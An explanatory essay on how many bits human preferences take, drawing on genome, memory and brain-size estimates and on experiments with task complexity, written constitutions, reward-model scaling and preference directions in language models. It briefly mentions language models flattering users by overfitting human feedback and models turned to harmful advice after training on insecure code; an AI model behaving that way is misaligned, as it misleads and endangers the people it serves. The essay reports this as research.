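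The conclusion about labels also depends on the assumption in Cao's model that each target is drawn afresh and the machine must act on it after a single signal. Signals about earlier targets therefore add nothing about the current one. A person's preferences usually last longer than one question. Suppose there are 1,024 possible targets and each answer carries 0.19 bits. Fano's inequality implies that the machine picks the wrong target at least 88 per cent of the time after one answer. But if the target stays the same and the person's mistakes are independent, n answers can carry up to 0.19n bits, and after 48 answers the inequality no longer rules out picking the right target every time.

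More answers would stop helping if the person formed a judgement once and then kept reporting it. Someone who remembers a miserable holiday as a happy one may recommend it every time a machine asks, and the later answers will add no information about how they felt at the time. In that case the capacity of the first stage limits the information in all the answers together, and the machine would have to learn from another source, such as the person's diary. Cao's theorems instead assume that the noise in each sample is independent of the rest.

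Cao also suggests that a machine that has extracted all the useful information from human feedback will start to fit the quirks of the feedback channel, and that this may help explain why language models flatter their users. To test this, researchers would need to know the capacity of human judgement in bits. Cao doesn't estimate this capacity for any person or task, and lists measuring it as a priority for future work.

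## Estimates from genes, memory and brains

All of these bounds depend on how many bits a person's preferences take, and the megabyte used so far was only an example. People who argue about the real figure tend to use numbers from biology and psychology, such as the size of the genome or the storage needed for a brain. None of these numbers measures preferences, so it matters what each one bounds and whether the bound is upper or lower.

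### Preferences and the full state

A person's full state is everything physically true of their brain and body, including whatever makes them prefer one thing to another. Anyone who had the full state and a rule for reading preferences off it could write down V. Apart from a small term, therefore,

K(V) ≤ K(state) + length of the extraction rule.

This is an upper bound, so preferences may take much less information to describe than the state that determines them. A company's annual profit, for example, is calculated from millions of receipts but is a single number.

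The extraction rule adds to the information needed, because it has to contain what behaviour leaves out about the planner. But much of the rule is probably the same for everybody, so a machine that serves a million people could reuse that part for all of them.

Much of the state is clearly not preference. A cyclist's sense of balance is stored in the brain, but losing it would change what the cyclist can do much more than what they want. Most memories also have little effect on preferences. Someone who forgets a hotel room number from ten years ago still wants the same things. But a description of what someone wants would be wrong if it left out their memory of a promise to a dying parent.

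Preferences about the outside world depend on concepts. If Anna wants her brother to recover from an illness, V has to identify the brother and specify what recovery is. A machine with some knowledge of medicine and the family needs only a few bits for this, while one that starts with nothing needs an account of health and illness. To help him, the machine also needs to know which drug would cure him, but that information isn't part of what Anna prefers and may not be in her brain.

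If V represents preferences after reflection, different ways of reflecting can produce different versions of V from the same brain. What a smoker would want, for example, may depend on whether they think for an hour or a month, what they read and whom they talk to. The extraction rule therefore has to include the reflection procedure. The inequality also needs a further term for any facts the person learns while reflecting, unless the background knowledge θ already contains them.

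### The genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values and so requiring two bits. Gelbart (2013) multiplies these figures in *Compressing genomes* to get 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for one copy of each chromosome.

This is the storage space the sequence takes up, and the amount of information in it may be much smaller. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* points out that mathematicians define a bit in several ways, which give very different answers for DNA. A long stretch of repeats takes up space but compresses well, while another stretch may not compress at all even though changing it wouldn't affect the organism. According to *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022), biologists believe that at most 10 to 15 per cent of the genome encodes relevant information, which is 75 to 115 megabytes, and some of that describes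 organs other than the brain.

### What adults remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated the size of human memory by testing people. The more common method is to count synapses, the connections between neurons, and assume that each stores a few bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* objects that estimates of the number of synapses range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ and that nobody knows how many of them store memories.

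*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one of Landauer's methods, which used picture recognition. He imagined that the brain stores each picture as a random code and asked how long the codes must be to explain how well people recognize the pictures.

In an experiment that illustrates the calculation, Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, and they later recognised them with 83 per cent accuracy. Suppose each test paired an old photograph with a new one, and the person guessed whenever both matched a stored code. An error rate of 17 per cent then means that 34 per cent of the new photographs falsely matched a code, because half the guesses would be right. This implies about 24,000 possible codes, or 14.6 bits per photograph and 2.9 bits per second of looking.

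Landauer's own rates were 2.3 bits per second for pictures and 1.2 for careful reading. Over the waking hours of 70 years, these rates give 3.4 billion and 1.8 billion bits, respectively. After an allowance for forgetting, the total is 1.4 billion bits. He rounded his various estimates to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about random codes. The test asks only whether someone has seen a photograph before, and a computer filter designed for that question could match people's score with about 1.6 bits per photograph, so 14.6 bits isn't the minimum needed. On the other hand, Landauer's tests covered pictures, text and words, and would have missed the skill of riding a bicycle or the unease someone feels at the smell of a hospital. A billion bits is therefore a reasonable estimate of a certain kind of memory, but not a strict upper or lower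 bound. When Lawrence Hunter criticised the method in 1988, Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities".

*How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen that also describes Standing's experiment, reaches similar sizes by other routes. People who review flashcards for ten minutes a day could permanently learn at most about 240,000 cards in 80 years. At under a kilobyte each, that is less than 240 megabytes. Short-term memory takes in about one digit, or 3.3 bits, per second, which over 80 years comes to 8.4 billion bits, or one gigabyte. (The essay gives 8.3 gigabytes, apparently by reading bits as bytes.)

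A person's learned preferences should fit into a small part of Landauer's billion bits, since names, faces and facts must take up most of them. This assumes that people store preferences in much the same way as knowledge, which nobody has tested.

### The words of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information a person acquires by learning English. For each part of the language, they subtracted the learner's uncertainty after learning from the uncertainty before. Their best guess for the total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a range of 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

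Meanings make up almost all of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that they take 12 million bits, assuming 40,000 words and idioms, with one bit for each of the 300 dimensions in a space of meanings. Grammar takes only about 700 bits. They estimated this by counting the ways to divide each of 111 textbook sentences into phrases, using sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English.

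Their lower estimate for meanings assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words. There are 40,000! possible matchings, so learning the right one takes about 554,000 bits, or 14 per word instead of 300. The amount of information needed to learn a language therefore depends heavily on what the learner starts with. Even the 300-bit estimate treats the dimensions of meaning as given, much as a single number for "elephant" does.

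A machine that starts without language would have to learn most of these bits before people could tell it much about their preferences in words. If a machine already knows English, these bits are part of θ, so they don't count toward K(V|θ).

### A whole brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much storage a computer emulation of a human brain would need, in a table reprinted in Gwern's essay. For a model of individual neurons, they assumed 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, with four bytes to record where each connection leads and four for its current state. The total is 8,000 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits. A coarser model that tracks populations of neurons takes 50 terabytes, and a finer one that tracks proteins takes 10 million terabytes.

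*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides emulation into reading the state of one brain and knowing how brains work in general. The 8,000 terabytes cover only the first. An emulation built with both could show what the person would do in any situation, but finding out what they prefer would still require the extraction rule.

A person's behaviour probably depends on far less than 8,000 terabytes. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting half of the brain, and Gwern notes that these patients typically recover well. He also compares the brain with AlphaGo Zero, a program of perhaps 300 megabytes that plays the board game Go better than any human. If a brain can store a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) and uses its storage as efficiently as the program does, a Go champion's knowledge of the game takes up less than 0.00003 per cent of that storage.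 That would be oddly little for someone who has studied Go full-time since childhood, so the brain more likely stores things redundantly, perhaps so that it can survive damage.

### A guess at the size of human values

In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Roger Dearnaley tries to estimate directly how much information about human values a machine would need before people could trust it to look after them tolerably well and to keep learning.

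Dearnaley bases his lower figures on books about caring for animals and children. He expects that a capable machine could manage one animal species after reading ten 1,000-page volumes on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, which is about 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with plenty of pictures. He also guesses 100 megabytes for raising children. A handful of parenting books, about 10 megabytes, can make a noticeable difference to how well parents do, and he supposes that everything parents have learned is ten times larger. His upper figure is for a library of a hundred large volumes on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology, which might take a terabyte with illustrations. This gives a range of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes.

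At Shannon's rate of about one bit per letter, good compression would shrink a book's plain text to an eighth of its size, but Dearnaley considers that difference too small to matter in so rough an estimate. He also assumes that the machine has a good language model to predict how people would react, because parents and zookeepers bring a lot of knowledge that isn't in the books. His estimate is for a starting point, and he writes that a full account of human values in a usable form "might be truly vast".

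Dearnaley supports the estimate with a thought experiment. People find a planet whose intelligent inhabitants have died out, leaving their genomes, libraries and internet. They decide to raise a new generation of alien children, using remote-controlled puppets as parents. He thinks this would probably work, because the books would cover the basics, a language model trained on alien text could answer questions, and the children would soon complain about whatever was wrong. If he's right, the library contains enough data for this purpose, though possibly far more than necessary.

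| Estimate | Bits | What it limits, and from which side |
|---|---|---|
| Genome, raw (Gelbart) | 6 × 10⁹ | The inherited DNA sequence, from above. With experience and unlimited computing added, also V from above |
| Lifetime memory (Landauer) | about 10⁹ | An estimate of what an adult has learned. No strict bound on V |
| One language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ | An estimate of what a speaker has learned, given a space of meanings. No bound on V |
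| Neuron-level emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | The state at that level of detail, from above. With the extraction rule, also V from above |
| Human values (Dearnaley) | 8 × 10⁸ to 8 × 10¹² | A guess at an amount sufficient for a passable start. No lower bound on V |

None of the estimates in the table is a lower bound on V, so they can't establish that a machine needs a lot of data.

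### The genome argument

The genome is far smaller than the brain it helps to build, and some people conclude that human values can't be very complex. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* gives a general form of the argument, that describing a brain takes no more data than the fertilised egg contained plus any relevant data that came in later. Dearnaley applies the argument to values. Someone with unlimited computing power could take the genomes of humans and their crops, some biochemistry and some facts about the Earth, roughly ten gigabytes in all, and simulate whole societies to learn what people want. So describing the values that humans have by nature, leaving aside history and social context, takes at most about as many bits as the human genome contains.

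A common objection is that DNA is only a seed, which means nothing without something to interpret it. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argues that the interpreter, which includes protein folding, is more complex than the DNA. The reply there uses the example of Minecraft, a video game that generates an entire world from a short seed. A player who wants a particular arrangement of blocks that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try around 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find one that produces it.

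The reply is essentially right about description length. The program for a human has to include the interpreter, but the part that isn't in the genome is mostly the laws of physics and chemistry, which are short to state even though they take enormous computation to run. Those laws would be the same if humans had never evolved, so they are very unlikely to favour human values over the alternatives by more than a few bits. The egg cell also contains structures that the DNA doesn't fully specify. These add to the total, and counting everything in the egg, as the argument does, includes them.

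The objection about computing power is more serious. Dearnaley's proof of possibility has a quantum computer simulate every atom in a human body, and he concedes that this might require more computing power than even a superintelligent machine would have. The simulation therefore sets an upper limit on K, as Yudkowsky's re-run of evolution does, but not on the length of a description that a real machine could use.

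### Values learned from experience

People also learn many of their values, so the data they take in after conception may matter more than the genome. Gwern quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who observed that perception supplies about 10⁵ dimensions of constraint per second and that people live for about 10⁹ seconds. If each dimension supplied one bit, a lifetime's perception would total 10¹⁴ bits, nearly 17,000 times the raw genome, and a bound that includes all of it would hardly limit V.

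*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly concepts expressed in language, which people learn from what they hear and read and then connect to simpler innate rewards. On this view, adults who value fairness learned what it is in the same way they learned what a Tuesday is. The post describes itself as highly speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

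A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that the description length of a brain's innate reward function is a poor guide to the description length of its values. A brain, like an AI, can learn complicated values from complicated training data even if its reward function is simple.

Defenders of the genome argument can reply by distinguishing human values from whatever generates them. The genome limits how complex the generator can be. If researchers understood the generator, they could run it on experience like a human's and get values about as close to human ones as people's values are to each other's. This reply is compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex. A machine that used the generator would also need less data specifically about preferences, since ordinary records of human life could supply the rest. But nobody yet has a working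 description of the generator.

A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal description of a program), while describing everything an adult likes or desires would take millions or billions. The commenter's reason is that humans have about 25,000 genes but about 100 trillion synapses. But the number of synapses indicates how much a brain could store, not how much of it stores desires. Even at only ten bits per line, a billion lines would contain ten times as much information as an adult remembers, on Landauer's estimate. A million lines would contain about 1 per cent as much as an adult remembers, which is much easier to believe.

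### Can genes refer to learned concepts?

If genes can't contain much about values, that information must come from somewhere else. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly specify most human values, for a reason unrelated to the genome's storage capacity.

Turner begins with an AI whose makers want it to value trees. The AI will form some concept of a tree during training, but its makers can't write a program in advance to find that concept, because they don't know where it will be or what form it will take. Children likewise learn the concept of death, and Turner thinks the cortex, where they learn it, starts out with random connections. A gene therefore can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and attaches fear to them. The same goes for thoughts about family, other people's status or being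 cheated. Nerve cells from the eye, by contrast, run to predictable places, so genes could build a circuit that responds to a cute face and releases reward.

Turner argues against solving the problem by assuming that everybody's concepts form in roughly the same places, because people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in these people, who still care about others.

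A critic replied that animals had elaborate circuits controlling hunger and fear long before the cortex evolved, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting these circuits' signals. A concept such as a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon would therefore become linked to fear without any gene having to specify where the brain stores it. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that genes could influence abstract concepts this way.

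Another reply, from a commenter on Turner's post, is that a crude innate detector can stand in for a concept until the brain has learned it. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby. This is nearly always its mother, so the chick becomes attached to her before it has learned to recognise her. If a human or a glider is there instead, the chick may become attached to that. The commenter thinks that sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy begin in similar ways, and cites their well-known misfires as evidence. For example, close relatives who grow up apart don't develop the usual lack of attraction to each other.

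Turner objected that a chick can see or hear what it imprints on, but he couldn't think of a proxy reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. After one discussion, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at 8 per cent, and he later lowered it to 3 per cent.

Heritability studies don't settle the matter, because genes can influence values indirectly even if Turner is right. *The heritability of human values* criticises Turner's approach on behaviour-genetic grounds, and Gwern cites a review of twin studies in which genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in the average trait. But a gene that made sugar taste less sweet, for example, would change what someone orders for dessert without containing any concept of cake.

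The genome argument also still holds. Turner accepts that genes help to specify the whole adult brain indirectly, and an upper bound on description length doesn't depend on how directly they do it. His argument changes the explanation of where the complexity comes from. Both he and the commenter who described the chicks believe that fairly simple innate circuits lead people to values involving concepts much too complex for the circuits to contain.

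If a machine already has the concepts, picking out one of 40,000 takes about 15 bits, however complex the concept is. A list of a thousand things that people care about would therefore take about 15,000 bits, which is tiny compared with any estimate in the table. Specifying how much each thing matters, when it matters and how it trades off against the others would take more, perhaps much more.

### The shared part and the individual part

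Most of what is true of one person's preferences is true of nearly everybody's. Almost everyone prefers warmth to frostbite. A description of one person can therefore start from a description of an average human and add the differences:

K(person) ≤ K(average human) + K(person | average human),

again up to a small term. The average human here is a typical person who serves as a reference, since literally averaging people's preferences could produce something that nobody wants.

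A person's genome takes much less space to store as a list of differences from a prototype. Gelbart assumes that the two differ in 0.1 per cent of positions, or 3 million places. Listing the places and the new letters takes about 39 million bits, or 5 megabytes, compared with 750 megabytes for the whole genome. Gwern cites one method that needs about 125 megabytes for a person's differences, but thinks better methods might need only a few megabytes. Many differences are common in the population or run in families, so a good code can describe them briefly.

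Gwern argues that if someone had an average human brain on a computer, turning it into a particular person would take far fewer bits than it took to specify the average brain. That would make it more feasible to reconstruct a person from genes, diaries, emails and test results.

He stresses that almost all human traits correlate with each other and that genes predict many of them, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds when measured in bits. A genome that perfectly revealed the heritable half of a trait's variation would save only half a bit of the 3.3 needed to describe the trait to within a tenth of a standard deviation. Knowing another trait with a correlation of 0.5 saves 0.2 bits, and one with a correlation of 0.1 saves less than 0.01. Many weak correlations can add up, but a learner would still need most of the 3.3 bits from the person. How well real studies predict individuals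 has to be measured.

To copy a person completely, the individual part must also include their memories, which could take up to a billion bits by Landauer's estimate. Gwern replies that memories nobody can easily recall may not be crucial to personal identity, and that past events that matter leave effects others can observe. If childhood abuse left someone unable to form relationships, a record of their adult life would show the inability even if it didn't mention the abuse. This argument works better for preferences than for identity, because a machine serving someone who dislikes crowds needs a record of the dislike but usually not of how it began.

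A person's own writing can also be large enough to describe many preferences, but it is too small to describe a brain at the level of neurons, which would take about 8,000 terabytes. Gwern calculates that someone typing 100 words a minute for every waking moment of their life would produce 22.4 gigabytes. He estimates that a diary kept for ten minutes a day over 60 years would come to under two megabytes, and that a set of intelligence and personality tests would provide between 1 and 100 bits.

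In 2010 two people on LessWrong disagreed about which of the two parts matters. One argued that specifying human values doesn't require a description of the environment, because people share most of it and development tends to reach the same result despite small disturbances (canalisation). The other replied that this would shorten the description of a second person's values once one person's were stored, but not the description of the first person or of humans in general. The first answered that the machine would live in the same world as people, so the information about the environment was already there. The second wasn't persuaded that this made the first person easy to specify.

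The second person was right about K(average human), which similarity between people does not reduce. But K(average human | θ) is the quantity that matters for a machine, and a reply to Dearnaley suggests that a snapshot of the internet would make it much lower.

The balance between the two parts also depends on how many people the machine serves. Suppose the shared part takes 100 million bits and each person's differences take 100,000. For a machine with one user, the shared part is 99.9 per cent of the total. With a million users, the individual differences come to 100 billion bits, and the shared part is 0.1 per cent. Pre-training might supply all of the shared part, but each user would still have to supply whichever of their own 100,000 bits the machine couldn't predict.

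## Experiments on how much must be added to a language model

Before a language model learns anything about a particular user, it goes through pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training. Pre-training adjusts the model to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, in much of which people complain, give advice, review products or explain what they regret. Predicting this text well is easier if the model's parameters capture what people tend to want. For example, a story continues differently after a character loses her job than after she wins a prize, and a model that did not represent which event she would welcome would predict both continuations badly. The background knowledge θ may therefore contain most of the shared part of human preferences, which would make K(V|θ) far smaller than K(V).

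Nobody can compute K(V|θ), but it is at most the length of any program that makes the model act on V. The lower bound on data from description length can't exceed that length either. A learner may still need more data, because finding a short program can take much more data than the program contains.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured such programs for three tasks. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program whose average score on the task is at least δ:

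C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ }

The conditional version, C(T_δ|θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score when it can use the model's parameters θ. The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ|θ) is the information the model contains about the task. Like the difference between K(V) and K(V|θ), it is at most about K(θ). Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, C(T_δ) and C(T_δ|θ) allow mistakes. For example, a program that solves 90 per cent of a set of mathematics problems meets the standard δ = 0.9 even if it gets the rest wrong.

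Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted to clarify a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. They had trained a pre-trained model to follow instructions well using only 1,000 examples. Critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training.

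Under the new definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ|θ). Both sides can then be right, because a short program may achieve a good score while the last few percentage points require a much longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how the score rises with program length, without setting a threshold for "short".

### Short programs for three tasks

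Their programs are Python scripts plus any data files the scripts load. Software libraries count as part of the computer. Some programs put text before every question, such as a few solved examples or an explanation of the task. Others store training examples and fine-tune the model on them (continue its training) before it answers any questions. The longest programs store either a complete set of fine-tuned parameters or an adapter, which is a set of extra parameters that the researchers trained in advance.

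The programs store text compressed by the model itself, so each example takes up only the bits needed to encode what the model couldn't have predicted.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and requests with an easily checked condition, such as writing only in lower case. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference translation, up to a maximum of 100.

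| Pre-trained model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics | 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Instruction following | 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | School mathematics | 50 billion | 58.4% |

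Without any added text, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for Olmo3-32B to solve 72.2 per cent. Most of that program only loads the model and gives it the question. The script for the prompting methods takes 3,704 bits. If this program used a prompt, as most of the best very short programs did, the text of the prompt took only about 650 bits.

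Instruction following needed far longer programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that all three pre-trained models scored best with programs just over 10 million bits long, or about 1.25 megabytes, but they also give a figure of 25 million bits for Olmo3-7B.

The figure of 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 is the size of a complete set of fine-tuned parameters, and the true complexity must be much lower. The researchers produced these parameters from a training set that SmolLM3 can compress to about 30 million bits. A program containing the compressed training set and the exact training settings should be able to rebuild the same parameters, and would be less than a thousandth as long. Other researchers had compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter, which would still be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3.

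The relationship between these lengths and the amount of data a learner needs depends on the method. If a program stores the examples it learns from, data of the program's length is enough for that learner, leaving aside the choice of settings. An adapter can be much shorter than the data used to train it. The researchers trained adapters for mathematics on a set of 395,000 examples but counted only the bits in the finished adapter.

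### Information moved into the model

Developers usually continue with post-training, in which a model learns from instructions, conversations and people's judgements of its answers. This raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent in mathematics and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent in instruction following. After post-training, programs of more than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) no longer added much.

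However, the information that the long programs had supplied was still needed, and it was now in θ. SmolLM3's developers used about 150 gigabytes of text for post-training, and Olmo3's used about 180. Both sets included training examples for the mathematics and instruction-following tasks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. Similarly, a new user may need to add very little to a model that a company has already given a million judgements about what people want, but the model still needed those judgements.

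All the measured lengths are upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find some by storing a few training examples and a few parameters that controlled how much each one counted. These programs were no better than the existing ones, which is weak evidence that the bounds are close to the true values. The researchers also couldn't estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so they couldn't measure how much information the models contain about each task.

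None of the three tasks is about values. The answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, and in the instruction-following task the request includes the condition. One could apply the definition to preferences by treating situations as the inputs and scoring a program by how many of a person's judgements it reproduces. Because this score is an average, it would still hide rare but serious mistakes, as the Occam bound does.

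### Written principles as compressed preferences

In constitutional AI, a language model judges another model's responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers use its judgements for training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, starting with people's choices between pairs of responses and looking for a short list of principles from which a model can reconstruct those choices. A model first suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite response. The method then merges similar principles, tests how often each one picks the response that people chose, and keeps the best.

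They tried this on 65 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between answers to instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices, so the principles brought no improvement. The researchers then swapped every label, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the swapped labels in a separate test set. Principles derived from the 65 comparisons raised this to 66 per cent. In another test, principles derived from 324 comparisons raised agreement from 34 to 61 per cent.

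The 65 labels carried at most 65 bits, so everything else in the principles came from GPT-4o or from the responses themselves. A single bit, telling GPT-4o to choose whichever response it would normally reject, would have been enough to raise the agreement from 27 to 73 per cent. This bit separates a person's preferences from their exact opposite, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that neither behaviour nor simplicity could supply it. The result also depended on the model using the principles, since GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same lists.

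*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) used six combinations of models to derive constitutions of 30 principles from three datasets. At 20 words per principle and Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, one of these constitutions takes about 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes. A 20,000-word constitution, in which a company describes in detail how its model should behave, would take about 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. The model that reads the constitution might compress it further.

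These documents are short, but the 30 principles predict people's choices only roughly. With the original method, a model following the principles predicted 64.5 per cent of the choices in new comparisons. After Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones, the model predicted 65.5 per cent.

Such a list compresses the choices only slightly, as measured by the two-part code from minimum description length. If both responses in every pair are already known, recording which one people chose takes one bit per comparison. A rule that is right 65.5 per cent of the time lowers this to about 0.93 bits, a saving of 0.07 bits. A constitution of 3,600 bits therefore shortens the total description only after about 51,000 comparisons.

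Written principles are useful because people can read and edit them, and a model can apply them to new cases. Findeis and colleagues describe the compression of preferences into principles as lossy and suggest that an ordinary reward model may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

A list of principles also leaves decisions to its reader. If one principle favours accuracy and another favours brevity, the list doesn't specify which takes priority. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the original lists with a majority vote in which each relevant principle counted once. The two methods chose the same response in only 73 per cent of comparisons. Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 73 per cent of the time, while a single model agreed with itself about 81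 per cent of the time.

Putting the principles in a fixed order of priority could remove some of this ambiguity, and for 30 principles the order takes only log₂ 30!, or about 108 bits, to specify. But people's priorities often vary with the situation. Someone may want a short answer while driving and a complete one while choosing a mortgage, and every such condition makes the constitution longer. Clifford and colleagues raised the model's agreement with the majority vote to 78 per cent by improving the principles, so part of the problem was vague wording.

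### More comparisons for reward models

Developers can also train a reward model, which scores responses, directly on people's comparisons instead of writing their preferences down. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million after checking them. On a benchmark of real human choices, their model with 8 billion parameters picked the response people preferred 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent for an earlier model of the same size trained on about 80,000 comparisons.

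With 325 times as many comparisons, the score rose by about 8 percentage points, though some of the gain came from better labels and a different underlying language model. The information each prediction supplied about a choice roughly tripled, from about 0.04 bits at 62.2 per cent accuracy to about 0.13 bits at 70.6 per cent. Model size also mattered, and the smallest model in the new series, with 600 million parameters, reached only 65.3 per cent.

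The 26 million labels contain far less than 26 million bits from people. Human annotators worked only on the first stage, which produced about a million comparisons. Language models labelled many of those, guided by human-labelled examples. In the second stage, language models and reward models did all the checking. Liu and colleagues attribute their results to careful selection as well as the quantity of data.

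Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examine how much a model's responses can improve when the data contain M comparisons. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of the responses are suitable for any given prompt. They also limit how far training may move the model's choices from those of the original model. This limit, B, is a divergence measured in natural logarithms, and choosing the best of N responses uses up roughly ln N of it. The average improvement in reward over the original model is then at most

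σ √(2 × min{B, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The learner has no information about any other response and can expect only the average reward from it. At best, the learner therefore finds the highest reward among 2M random draws, which rises very slowly as the number of draws increases.

This gives a lower bound on data. Even if every response suited every prompt, an improvement of four standard deviations would need at least 1,490 comparisons, and an improvement of five would need at least 134,000. However, the bound depends on the assumption that rewards are independent, meaning that a comparison gives no information about responses it doesn't include. A real language model can learn from one rude response that people dislike other rude responses too, so it may need much less data.

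Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in improvement and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels in place of people, so the experiment measured how fast small models learn a large model's preferences, which may be more consistent than a person's.

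Preferences can be complex even when additional comparisons bring diminishing returns. In the theory behind the formula, every response has its own independent reward, so the rewards have no short description, but the first few thousand comparisons still bring most of the improvement. A learner can choose good responses while knowing only a tiny part of V.

The formula is also relevant to the dispute over fragility, because it indicates how far a model can safely be optimised against a learned reward. Aouad and colleagues recommend limiting divergence from the original model to a B of about ln(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about one bit. A powerful optimiser could therefore quickly exceed the limit that the data support, at least where the learner can't generalise from one response to another.

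### Preferences along a few directions

A language model may be able to supply the features that a linear reward model needs. It represents each response as a long list of numbers, and a reward model built on it usually computes the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, studied how many directions are needed. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the model's list of numbers for the rejected response from its list for the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. One of the models, with 2 billion parameters, produces lists of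 2,048 numbers, so it has 2,048 directions.

The first direction alone predicted 73.5 per cent of the choices in a standard benchmark, slightly more than the 73.3 per cent for a direction trained on preferences in the usual way. But when the preferred response was the more user-friendly one, the trained direction was close to chance, at 50.6 per cent, while another component reached 79.8 per cent on those choices. Combining up to 100 directions improved the results, and using more made little difference.

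Weighting the directions took very few examples. On a test of five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, five comparisons per quality (at most five bits) raised average accuracy from 71.4 to 90.0 per cent. However, 100 random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8 per cent, so much of the gain came from having many directions to choose from rather than from these particular directions.

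The labels have little influence on the components. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses only reverses the sign of the difference between them, and Luo and colleagues' formula gives the same components for a difference and its negative. The analysis therefore mainly finds how responses differ inside the model, and the labels are needed to choose a sign and weight for each component. Luo and colleagues' main results also come from networks that were already reward models, so preference data had already shaped their representations.

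The levelling off at 100 directions may be due more to the test than to human preferences. The tests allowed only five or fifteen comparisons, too few to weight 2,048 directions reliably. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which adding basic reward functions allows a finer description of a user but requires more data to determine their weights. Principal component analysis also ranks directions by how much the responses vary along them, so a preference that matters in one comparison in 100,000 could be among the last, even if ignoring it would be disastrous. Luo and colleagues did not check whether the last directions contain noise or meaningful subtleties.

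Other experiments suggest that a few directions inside a model carry a lot of moral information. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, and that a single direction often controls this change. If a model has one direction for "good" and "bad", a very short instruction might make it good in many ways at once.

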